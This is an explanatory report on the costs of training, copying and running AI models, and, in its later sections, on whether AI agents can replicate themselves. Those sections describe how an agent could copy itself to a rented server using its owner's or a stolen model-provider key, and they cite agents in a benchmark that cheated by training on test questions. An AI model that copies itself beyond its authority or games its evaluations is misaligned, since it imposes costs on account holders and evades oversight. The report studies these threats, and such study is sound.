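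In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that these included models that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. At the prices in the worked example, the final run for such a model would cost less than about $190 million. Post-training might push the price higher, since the FLOP figure includes it, according to a clarification from Anthropic quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

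Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training computation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The next day, one such outsider, a forum user named Vladimir Nesov who had published detailed guesses about the size of Anthropic's models, lowered an estimate for some versions of Claude Opus from about 50,000 H100 chips' worth of computing to about 25,000.

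The word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for exceptions, and Nesov suspects that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the figure may be a poor guide to how much computation they use. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the figure, but the company gains nothing obvious by understating its computation, and McCandlish said that publishing the figure hurt the company competitively.

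Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same ability a year later with about a sixth of the computation. This improvement is hard to measure because models soon reach the top of any one test. Their statistical method puts many tests and models on a single scale, so researchers can compare models that never took the same tests.

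Some of the improvement comes from post-training. Radar Digital reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. A developer can therefore improve a model noticeably without paying for better pre-training, though it must still pay for the reinforcement learning.

A newcomer with a small budget may see less than the full sixfold gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. To adapt his hypothetical example, a method might save 10% of the computation in a small run and three quarters of it in a very large one. Finding the improvements also costs money. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier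 AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to pre-training used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and found that the computation needed to develop the resource-intensive ones doubled every year. Much of the leading companies' research spending presumably pays for this kind of work, and the savings then reach everyone who learns the method.

### Why the total keeps rising

Companies spend more on training each year, even though it is quickly getting cheaper, because they are not training the same model each time.

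If the most expensive training run costs $100 million in some starting year and current trends hold, the budget for the top run will grow 3.5-fold a year. The cost of training a model as capable as the original will fall about ninefold a year, because better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of six each year and better chips cut the price of each unit of computation by a factor of 1.49.

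| Year | The most expensive run | Matching the starting year's best model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $350 million | $11 million |
| 2 | $1.2 billion | $1.3 million |

A developer in year 1 could save $89 million by matching last year's model, but its new model would be no better than the old one. Spending $350 million instead buys about five times the computation, which, with better algorithms, achieves what would have taken about 31 times the computation a year before. As long as customers pay for the improvement, developers have a reason to buy more computation each time the price falls. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a classic Jevons paradox, after the economist who observed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

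The table is only an illustration, and its last column is more doubtful than the middle one. The last column includes only the cost of the final run and assumes the developer already has the data and knows the methods. The growth rates also rest partly on outsiders' estimates of the computation used in training. If those estimates have been too high for Anthropic's recent models, the cost of the top runs has grown more slowly than the middle column suggests, and efficiency has probably improved faster than sixfold.

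With those reservations, the two columns suggest that only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable model of the year, but that many more organisations could afford to match a model from two or three years earlier. Those organisations' training runs would be small enough to escape notice. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, because it decided that rules starting at the higher figure could miss some capable models. In the worked example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $19 million.

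### Chips

Training a new model requires a supply of chips as well as money. According to *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, half the growth rate of the computation used in leading training runs.

The computing used for training can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, because runs can last longer and the leading developers can take a larger share of the world's computing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of that computing in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* includes the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta and still puts the total at probably under half. But the share can't grow past 100%, so within a few years the leading developers may be able to expand only as fast as factories can make chips.

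AI chip production is rising, though unevenly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Because the newer chips were also more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled. Meanwhile, the high-speed memory attached to AI chips accounts for 63% of the cost of their components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

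The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has computing power equal to about 1.5 million H100 chips. If a developer could use all of them for a single run at 30% of maximum speed, the run would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than three days. Coordinating so many chips on one job would be very hard, so the real time would be longer. Even so, a run of the size that produced most of the 2026 Claude models would use only a small part of such a site's yearly capacity.

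### Electricity and buildings

Electricity is a small part of the cost of training, though getting enough of it is a large part of the difficulty. If each chip in the worked example draws 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the run uses about 2.7 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 300 American homes use in a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, this costs about $220,000, or 5% of the rent, which is in line with the 2–6% that Cottier and colleagues found for larger models.

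The harder problem is getting enough power to one place at one time. The cluster in the example needs about 2.5 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial site can supply. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the cost study, estimated that Gemini Ultra, the largest of Google's first Gemini models, needed 35 megawatts. It also projected that AI supercomputers would need about a gigawatt by 2029. By November 2026 the largest AI data centres were already approaching that level, although the projection was for training machines and a data centre normally does many jobs at once.

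*The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, then $0.9 billion a year to operate. Servers make up about 60% of the total cost of owning one. Construction takes around two years, and can take longer if grid connections are scarce or local residents object. A company that wants to train a model much larger than its existing sites can handle may therefore wait longer for a new data centre than for the training run.

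These constraints limit only the largest training runs. The run in the worked example needs 2,048 chips for a month and a half, which a customer can rent from an existing data centre.

### Emissions, water and minerals

Developers have published few detailed accounts of the environmental impact of a large language model. One of the fullest is *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), in which the French developer Mistral AI assessed its model Mistral Large 2 with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency. The assessment covers the model's whole life cycle, including the manufacture of the servers and the electricity they use.

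By January 2025, Mistral Large 2 had caused emissions equivalent to 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water. It had also used up minerals equivalent to 660 kilograms of antimony, in a measure that weights each material by its scarcity. A kilogram of copper counts for almost nothing in this measure, while a kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kilograms of antimony, so the total is equivalent to about 280 kilograms of gold.

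Readers have often mistaken these totals for the footprint of training alone. *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions*, for example, attributes all 20,400 tonnes to training and compares them to a year's emissions from 4,400 petrol cars. The mistake is easy to make because Mistral introduces the figures as the footprint of training, then says they also cover 18 months of use. Mistral doesn't publish how much comes from each.

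Mistral does give separate figures for use, which allow a rough estimate of training's share. A 400-token reply from its assistant, Le Chat, causes 1.14 grams of emissions, consumes 45 millilitres of water and uses minerals equivalent to 0.16 milligrams of antimony. If every reply over the 18 months had the same impact, Le Chat could have produced at most 4.1 billion replies before exceeding the mineral total, even if training had used no minerals. That many replies would cause 4,700 tonnes of emissions, less than a quarter of the total, so training would account for at least three quarters. The estimate for water is much less precise, because 4.1 billion replies could account for up to two thirds of the total, and training for as little as one third.

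This estimate assumes that Le Chat's figures are typical of all use of the model, which Mistral does not say. The mineral figures are the weakest in the assessment because Mistral had to approximate what goes into making an AI chip, for which no reliable inventory exists. Still, manufacturing clearly matters for minerals. Running the computers for training and use caused 85.5% of the emissions and 91% of the water consumption but only 29% of the mineral depletion, according to *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions*. Most of the rest came from making, moving and disposing of equipment.

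Neither the totals nor the division would apply directly to a 2026 model. Mistral found that a model's impact per token of output rises roughly in proportion to its size, but the electricity source, the cooling system and the age of the chips also matter. A model's footprint also keeps growing for as long as people use it, while the training part stays fixed.

An assessment of only the final training run would leave out the chip time used for research, just as it would leave out the money spent on that research. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* counts the chip time for Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters from the French laboratory Kyutai. The total includes early experiments, failed runs and debugging as well as the training that produced the finished model.

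## What it costs to copy and run an existing model

Anyone who has a trained model's weights can run another copy for the price of transferring the file and renting a computer. The cost depends mainly on the file's size, the network's speed and the hourly price of chips.

### Memory

A chip runs a model quickly only if the weights are in its own memory. The memory required is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, plus some working space. At two bytes per parameter, a common choice, Qwen3.6-27B takes up 54 GB. An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB, so the model fits on one chip with about 26 GB to spare.

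Most of the working space goes to the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token already processed so that the computer does not have to recalculate them for each new one. Instances can share the weights, but each needs its own cache, which grows with the length of the text. Figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) imply that Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, needs about 280 MB of cache for 8,000 tokens and 4.5 GB for 128,000.

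Larger models need several chips. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 122 billion parameters, which take up 244 GB at two bytes each and need at least four H100s. Storing each parameter in one byte halves the memory needed, usually with a small loss of accuracy. Air and colleagues ran this model on two H100s, so they presumably used a compressed version.

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 TB even at half a byte each. aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026) found that the model left no room for the cache on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which have about 1.5 TB of memory in total. The testers had to use eight B300s, which have 2.3 TB. A much smaller model, with one or two billion parameters, can fit on an Android TV box.

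### Moving the file

A byte is eight bits, so the 54 GB file contains 432 gigabits and takes a little over seven minutes to send at one gigabit per second. Kimi K3 takes about three hours at the same speed. Over a home connection that uploads at 10 megabits per second, the 54 GB file would take 12 hours and Kimi K3 would take 13 days.

The size of the weights offers some protection against copying over a slow connection, but little inside a data centre. It offers even less for an open-weight model, because the new machine can download the file from a public website.

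Some cloud companies charge for data that leaves their network. At nine cents a gigabyte, sending the smaller file would cost about $5 and sending Kimi K3 about $126. Installing the inference program and loading the weights on the new machine also takes at least a few minutes.

### Renting the chips

Running the copy soon costs more than making it. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that, by one index, customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 GPU in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Large cloud companies can charge even more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists prepaid H100s from Amazon at $5.97 an hour.

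At $2.74 an hour, one H100 costs $66 a day, or $24,000 a year. It draws about as much electricity as an American home.

Rental prices for older chips have been rising, although they normally fall. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Chips for immediate rental had sold out, so someone with a model's weights and enough money might still have had nowhere to run the model.

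Prices for newer chips are less certain. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists the B300 at $10.85 an hour and the B200 at $9.52 in late November. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the B200 at only $3.68, apparently for April. Prices may have risen between those dates, but the two sources also measure them differently. The table uses the $10.85 B300 price, so running Kimi K3 could cost less than half the figure shown.

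| Model | Size of weights | Chips | Transfer at 1 gigabit per second | Rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, two bytes per parameter | 54 GB | One H100 | 7 minutes | $24,000 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one byte | 122 GB | Two H100s | 16 minutes | $48,000 |
| Kimi K3, half a byte | 1.4 TB | Eight B300s | 3 hours | $760,000 |

Spending more can buy a much more capable system. aistack gave several models the same 64 coding tasks. A small model on a single chip solved about a third of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 62.5% and Kimi K3 solved 86.4%. The tasks may have been in Kimi K3's training data, which would make its score too high.

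### How many instances a training run is worth

A simple calculation compares the computation needed to train a model with the computation needed to run it. Training takes about 6ND FLOP for a model with N parameters that processes D tokens. Generating a token takes only about 2N, because the computer multiplies and adds once for each parameter and has no errors to trace back or corrections to make. The number of tokens that the training computation could have generated is therefore

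6ND / 2N = 3D.

The size of the model cancels out. Suppose D is 36 trillion, more than twice the figure assumed in the earlier training example. The computation used for training could then generate 108 trillion tokens. An instance that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 1.6 billion a year, so that is enough to run about 68,000 instances for a year. If training took three months, the same chips could run four times as many instances at once, or about 270,000.

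Public statements about huge numbers of AI workers often compare training and running in this way. *Counting AGIs* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicting that the resources used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances of it". It also quotes an earlier estimate that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each producing ten words a second.

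### Why the real number is lower

The 3D rule counts arithmetic, but the speed of a running model is often limited by how fast the chip can read the weights from memory. An H100 running one instance of Qwen3.6-27B has to move all 54 GB of weights from its memory to its processing units for each token. This takes 16 milliseconds at the chip's top memory speed of about 3.35 TB a second, so the instance can write at most about 62 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token would take only about 0.05 milliseconds, so more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity is unused.

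Providers recover much of that capacity by running many instances together, because a single pass through the weights can produce a token for each of them. Memory for their caches then limits how many can run. If Qwen3.6-27B's cache were as compact as Kimi K2.6's, the spare 26 GB would hold about 90 instances with 8,000 tokens of text each, but only five with 128,000. If computing speed were the only limit, the chip could support 110 instances at 50 tokens a second each, assuming the 30% efficiency of the training example. For agents with 128,000 tokens of text each, the total of 68,000 instances would fall to about 3,000.

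Agents tend to have long texts because each command they run adds its output to the text the model has to process. In the coding sessions that Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* uses to test hardware, the average request contains about 27,000 tokens, while the median reply has about 150. Processing an input token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, so if the computer started afresh at every request, it would do roughly 180 times as much arithmetic on the input as on the reply. The cache avoids most of this repetition, but the computer still has to read the stored results for the whole text whenever it generates a token.

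Epoch AI estimated that 3.4 million of Nvidia's recent chips, all serving Kimi K2.6, could write 20 billion tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million, one-fortieth as many, with inputs of 128,000. It adjusted its calculation to match 111 measured runs.

Better software can make up part of the loss. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Hardware is also improving in ways that a FLOP count doesn't capture. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

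Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents at once using the most capable models. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) puts the number at about 1.9 billion with a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are estimates of what the hardware could support, and they don't account for whether anyone would pay to run that many agents.

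### Models that use only some of their parameters

Mixture-of-experts models need less arithmetic for each token, but not less memory. According to its developer's description, *Kimi K3* has 896 "experts", or blocks of parameters, and selects 16 of them for each token. With the parts it always uses, that makes 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion. Generating a token therefore takes about 208 billion FLOP, compared with 5.6 trillion if every parameter were active.

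The 3D rule still works for these models, because training also uses only the active parameters for each token. But the machine must keep all 2.8 trillion parameters in memory, since the next token may use different experts.

A model can therefore need relatively little computation per token but a lot of memory per copy. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 122 billion parameters but uses only 10 billion of them for each token (the "A10B" in its name), so each token takes less than half as much arithmetic as it does with Qwen3.6-27B. Yet the larger model needs more than four times as much memory at the same number of bytes per parameter.

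This favours organisations with many users, because somebody who wants only one instance has to rent nearly as much memory as somebody who wants a dozen. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 chips running Kimi K2.6 reaches its maximum output with about 870 simultaneous users, if their inputs are 8,000 tokens long. In aistack's test, the eight-chip server ran 16 sessions of Kimi K3. At the B300 price above, each session costs about $47,500 a year if all 16 are in use, but a single session running alone costs the full $760,000.

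### Copying only the instruction files

The cheapest copy to make contains no weights and relies on a hosted model. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became popular in early 2026, stores the details that distinguish one agent from another, such as its name, personality and standing instructions, in a few text files. These files total about 50 kilobytes, roughly a millionth of the size of Qwen3.6-27B's weights. The harness is free to download.

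Suppose an agent has its owner's password for a hosting company and a key for a model provider, a code that authorises requests and charges them to an account. To copy itself, the agent rents a server, installs OpenClaw on it, sends over the text files and starts the program. It may also copy its notes and a record of past work, but a megabyte of text takes only about a second to send over a slow home connection. Current agents can do each of these steps.

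The server might cost a few dollars a month, and some hosting companies offer small ones free. Nearly all the remaining cost is the model provider's charge for inference, which depends on how much the agent does. For an idea of the range, aistack reports that the median human employee uses about $140 of hosted AI a year, while those at the 99th percentile use almost $90,000.

A busy agent that calls a hosted model can cost more to run than one with its own copy of the weights. Some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day on AI, which Epoch AI converts to about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. At those rates, an agent writing 50 tokens a second without a break would cost about $260 a day with Claude or $52 with Kimi. A rented H100 running Qwen3.6-27B costs $66 a day, however much it writes. A hosted model is therefore much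 cheaper for an agent that works occasionally. For an agent that works constantly, the main advantage of a hosted model may be access to a better model.

The provider bills the owner of the key's account. If the agent gives its own key to the copy, the account owner pays for both and may first learn of the copy from an unexpectedly large bill. If the copy uses a stolen key, the victim of the theft pays.

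The provider can also stop the copy without finding its server, because the agent has to send the model a request for every step. Cancelling the key stops every copy that relies on it, and the provider can search for the same instruction files in requests from other accounts.

Switching to another provider's model, or to an open-weight model on rented chips, would get the copy running again but would require another account or more money.

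### The cost of one more instance

Copying a model costs about a millionth as much as training one of the same size. Sending a copy of Qwen3.6-27B costs around $5, while the final training run in the earlier example cost about $5 million. That run used 2.3 million chip-hours, enough to run a copy on one chip for 260 years.

The table gives rough costs for one more instance. Its last row is based on xAI's Grok 4, whose training run Epoch AI listed as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The training costs cover only the final run, at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour. The running cost in the top row assumes that 5 to 90 instances share an H100.

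| Way of getting one more instance | Cost to start | Time to start | Cost to run for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start it on a machine with spare capacity | Less than 1 cent | Seconds | $300–5,000 |
| Copy an agent's instruction files and use a hosted model | About $1 or less | Minutes | $100–100,000, depending on use |
| Copy a 27-billion-parameter model to a rented chip | About $5 | Under an hour | $24,000 |
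| Copy Kimi K3 to eight rented chips | About $400 | Several hours | $300,000–760,000 |
| Train a new 27-billion-parameter model | About $5 million | Seven weeks | $24,000 |
| Train a new model on the scale of Grok 4 | About $1 billion | Months | Depends on the model's size |

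## Making a new AI by training a successor

Copying a model's weights is far cheaper than training a new model, but every copy is identical. In experiments published in November 2026, Hintze tested whether a language model could train its own offspring and whether a line of them could evolve. A line can evolve only if its members reproduce, pass on their differences, and undergo selection, meaning that some differences lead to more offspring than others.

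Hintze compares five ways in which a model could reproduce:

| Method | What the child inherits | Source of differences | Cost of a child | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights file | The weights, exactly | None | A file copy | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Retrain from a program | The text of the program | Errors in writing out the program | Training a tiny model | Replicates and evolves |
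| Copy the weights with random changes | The altered weights | The random changes | A file copy | Dies out, freezes or stalls |
| Teach a child | The program and some of the parent's knowledge | Errors in the parent's output | Days of chip time | Copies the program well, the knowledge poorly |
| Copy the weights, then fine-tune | The weights and a body of training text | Changes to the text | One fine-tuning run | Not tested |

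### Retraining from a program

For the retraining experiments, Hintze used language models small enough to train from scratch in every generation, the largest with about 1.2 million parameters. A sandbox, a closed environment with no network access, gives the model the prompt "Let there be life!" and the model writes a short program. The sandbox runs the program, which creates a new model with random weights and trains it to write the same program in response to the same prompt. The sandbox then prompts the new model, and the cycle repeats. The program's text serves both as instructions and as something to copy, like the tape in von Neumann's machine.

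The first program was 1,791 bytes long. In each of three generations, the model wrote it out 20 times and produced 14 or 15 exact copies. The rest contained errors because a language model picks each character partly at random, and every error was fatal. In one copy, the filename "offspring.model" became "ox.tering.model", so the sandbox couldn't find the new model. Hintze then added comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. In one copy, "ever" became "evs." in a comment, and all 20 of that copy's offspring inherited the change.

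Selection could also improve a poor copier. Hintze built one that made exact copies only 5.5% of the time, and had 100 of them compete for a fixed amount of computation. After 16 generations, they made exact copies 92% of the time, because two mutations had slightly enlarged the network and raised its learning rate. In an earlier run that selected for speed alone, a mutant that barely trained its offspring took over, and the population died out one generation later.

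Another lineage carried a table of moves for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. It reached a perfect score in 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one chip. Hintze thinks a small replicator selected to exploit a security weakness is similarly "within reach", but that seems less certain. The solution to the game is a table of 64 letters, and each better letter raises the score a little. An attack on software often either works or fails, so there are fewer partial improvements to select.

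Earlier self-copying networks needed more outside help. The network in *Neural Network Quine* (2018) could output its own weights, but something else had to train it, and it copied itself less well when it also had to learn another task.

### Which models can write a replicator

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first program. To see whether other models could do the same, Hintze gave them a description of the sandbox and up to five attempts, with an error report after each failure. A program counted as a success only if its offspring also reproduced.

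Five of nine flagship models succeeded, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two failed, one returned no response, and a content filter blocked the request to Opus 5.5, even though that model had written such programs while working as Hintze's coding assistant. Of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B succeeded. None of the eighteen models that Hintze ran locally succeeded. Eleven of them had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and all eighteen ran in compressed form, which may have made the larger ones perform worse.

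Each successful model wrote a program that reproduces a tiny network, not the model itself. The network can only write out that program again.

### Mutating the weights

A model could avoid the cost of training by copying its own weights with small random changes. Hintze tried this with networks of about 10,000 weights. Each network wrote a program that copied the network with a few weights altered. The program also held a table of moves for the block game, and networks with better tables had more offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates.

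At the highest rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out. Most of the program was code, so most changes to it broke the replicator, and the damage built up faster than selection could remove it. Another 12 populations stopped evolving. Mutations had led their networks to write a "#" in the line that altered the weights, which turned the rest of the line into a comment. These networks made perfect copies and took over because none of their offspring were broken. When Hintze barred identical offspring from reproducing, all 80 new populations died out. At the lower rates, most populations survived but improved little, with average scores in the game rising from 50% to at most 60%.

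Larger models may tolerate random changes better. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The larger the model, the more often the altered version did better on a given task, though it usually did worse on others. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) got similar gains on most reasoning tasks without changing the weights. They added random preferences for certain words to the model's output, kept the variants that did best, and had those vote on each answer. Much of the benefit may therefore come from selecting the best variants and having them vote.

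Even if some variants are better than their parent at first, later ones may not be. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters by testing 30 random variants at every step. Early on, some variants beat their parent, but later none did. The parent kept improving only because the method combines all 30 changes, giving more weight to the better ones. A lineage in which each child comes from a single parent doesn't combine changes this way. Smaller changes sometimes produced a better child, but training with them made much less progress. None of these studies checked whether the altered models could still copy themselves, so it is still unknown whether Hintze's result applies to large models.

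### Teaching a child

A useful language model contains far more information than it could write in one program, so a child model that starts with random weights has to learn from its parent. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters and was originally trained on about 36 trillion tokens. The model was too small to devise a replicating program on its own, so Hintze first fine-tuned it to write one.

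The program has the parent generate a large amount of text without any prompt. It then creates a child network of the same design with random weights and trains it on that text. At each token, the child learns to match the probabilities the parent gave to every possible next token, which teaches it more than seeing only the token the parent chose. The child also occasionally trains on the program itself.

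Training a successor on 2 billion tokens took about two days on one Nvidia H200, which costs $100–200 to rent for that long. How much the successor retained from the original model depends on the measure.

| Measure | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Working copies of the program | – | 13 of 16 |
| Margin over chance on seven benchmarks, as a share of the parent's | 100% | 36% |
| Facts answered correctly, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
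| Agreement with the parent on the next token, in the parent's own text | – | 71% |
| Agreement with the parent on the next token, in answers to fact questions | – | 42% |
| Successful attempts at easy programming tasks | 81% | 39% |

A model's margin over chance is its score minus the score expected from guessing. If guessing scores 25% and the parent scores 65%, a child with 36% of the parent's margin scores about 39%.

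More text would help on some measures more than others. Hintze projects that a child trained on 10 billion tokens would answer 57 of the facts, but that its benchmark margin might never rise much above 41% of the parent's. This ceiling is uncertain because a straight line fits the benchmark data equally well. Hintze also says that such a child would know about two thirds of what its parent knows, which matches the projection for the facts but not for the benchmarks.

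Training 100 such children on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, would take about four and a half years, which Hintze calls infeasible for now. That is fair for a hobbyist, but 100 H200s working in parallel could train them all in ten days for $50,000–100,000 at the same rental price. A small company could afford that, though it would get only one generation of a very weak model.

The method also hasn't yet worked over several generations. Hintze produced one grandchild, trained on only 100 million tokens, and it had no working offspring. A child trained on equally little text also had none, so more text would probably have helped.

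A successor able to write its own replicator would also cost much more to train. Qwen3.6-27B, the smallest model that succeeded at writing one, is 45 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B. If cost grows in proportion to size, training a successor that large on 10 billion tokens would cost $22,000–45,000. An exact copy costs about $5 and keeps all of the original's abilities.

### Why rare knowledge disappears first

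The child correctly recalled half of the facts its parent was most confident about, but only a quarter of the others. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) drew wide attention to this kind of decline, which researchers call model collapse.

The main cause is sampling. Suppose a fact appears in one of every million passages that the parent writes. A sample of a million passages will miss it with a probability of (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. The child then can't learn the fact from the sample or teach it to a grandchild. A fact that appears in one of every thousand passages would turn up about a thousand times. Losing rare facts matters because most knowledge in training text appears infrequently, as Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing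 Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, add that a network may be unable to represent what it should learn, and that training may not find the best weights.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured the loss with very simple models that predict each word from the two before it. The first learned from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later one from text that mixed the previous model's output with fresh human text. After twelve generations, the training text contained the following share of the rare words it had started with:

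| Fresh human text in each generation | Rare words remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 86% |

A calculation based only on word frequencies and chance predicted these results to within three percentage points, so sampling explains nearly all the loss in these models.

### Whether real data or better teaching helps

Le's lineages also kept all their rare words when every generation trained on all the earlier text as well as the new text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found the same benefit across a range of models, although *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that some kinds of model can collapse badly even when trained this way.

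Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that fears of model collapse are exaggerated, because many experiments delete all the old data after each generation and real developers do not. The paper still treats the loss of rare data as a real threat. Its objection is weaker for a model that reproduces on its own, since the model may never have had the data its developer used. It could download public text if it had network access, but that would not restore anything its developer had taught it from private data.

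Filtering the parent's text before training a successor on it can help or hurt. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models on model output for ten generations. Keeping the 70% of passages that best conveyed their content to another model preserved the systematic link between sentence structure and meaning, while keeping a random 70% did not. But when Le kept the passages that a model of human text rated most probable, only 2% of the rare words survived, because probable passages contain few rare words.

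A lineage could also have one preserved ancestor teach every generation. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that models do not collapse if they learn only from stable sources, even when all their data is synthetic. Each child would still learn imperfectly, but the losses would not accumulate across generations. The drawback is that later generations would not inherit anything a child learned for itself.

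### Copying, then fine-tuning

Unlike exact copying, retraining produces differences that offspring can inherit and selection can act on, but it costs far more and loses knowledge. The frozen populations suggest that selection favours exact copying once a mutation makes it possible, so this kind of evolution may end itself.

However, copies with identical weights can still adapt somewhat. An agent could edit its instruction files before copying them, and later copies would inherit the edits. Hintze did not examine this route. It costs almost nothing, but it can only change how the model uses abilities it already has.

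To change the abilities themselves, a model could copy its weights and fine-tune the copy on a body of text that each generation inherits and alters. Hintze suggests this as a way out of the dilemma, but did not test it and knows of no system that does all of it. People already do much the same by hand. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on the Hugging Face website, found that child models overwhelmingly differ from their parents in particular directions, unlike random mutations.

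AI agents can do some of this work too. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100, worth about $27 at the rental price above, to improve small models with up to 4 billion parameters. One agent trained a model to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for the version its developer had released. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of training one, and choosing each successor by its test scores would reward both kinds of cheating.

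It is unclear how well knowledge would survive many rounds of successor training. Le compared lineages that kept fine-tuning the same weights with lineages that returned to the original weights each time, using 30% fresh text. In an invented world of 2,000 unchanging facts, the lineages that kept their weights answered 65% of questions correctly and the others 19%. When 40% of the facts changed in every generation, the lineages that kept their weights still gave more correct answers (28% against 12%), but they also gave more outdated ones (21% against 8%). On real scientific abstracts, keeping the weights made the loss of rare words worse.

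Fine-tuning a copy on its parent's output can also pass on traits that nobody chose. Xie and Hu describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned on that data, also came to prefer owls. The effect did not appear when the two models had different origins, but all the copies in a lineage would share an origin. A harmful trait could therefore pass to the next generation even if someone checked the training text and found no sign of it.

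## Tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves

Copying a model to another machine costs a few dollars, so price does little to stop an AI system from replicating. The harder part is finding a machine, getting permission to run programs there, transferring the weights and harness, and making an inference program work on unfamiliar hardware. The system counts as self-replicating only if the copy can then do the same.

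Researchers have tested AI systems on parts of self-replication since 2023 and on most of it since 2026. Success rates range from 0% to 90%, but they can't be compared directly because each team did a different share of the work in advance. A system that copies itself 90% of the time onto a machine it already controls may be less capable than one that has to break into the machine first and succeeds a third of the time.

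### Early tests

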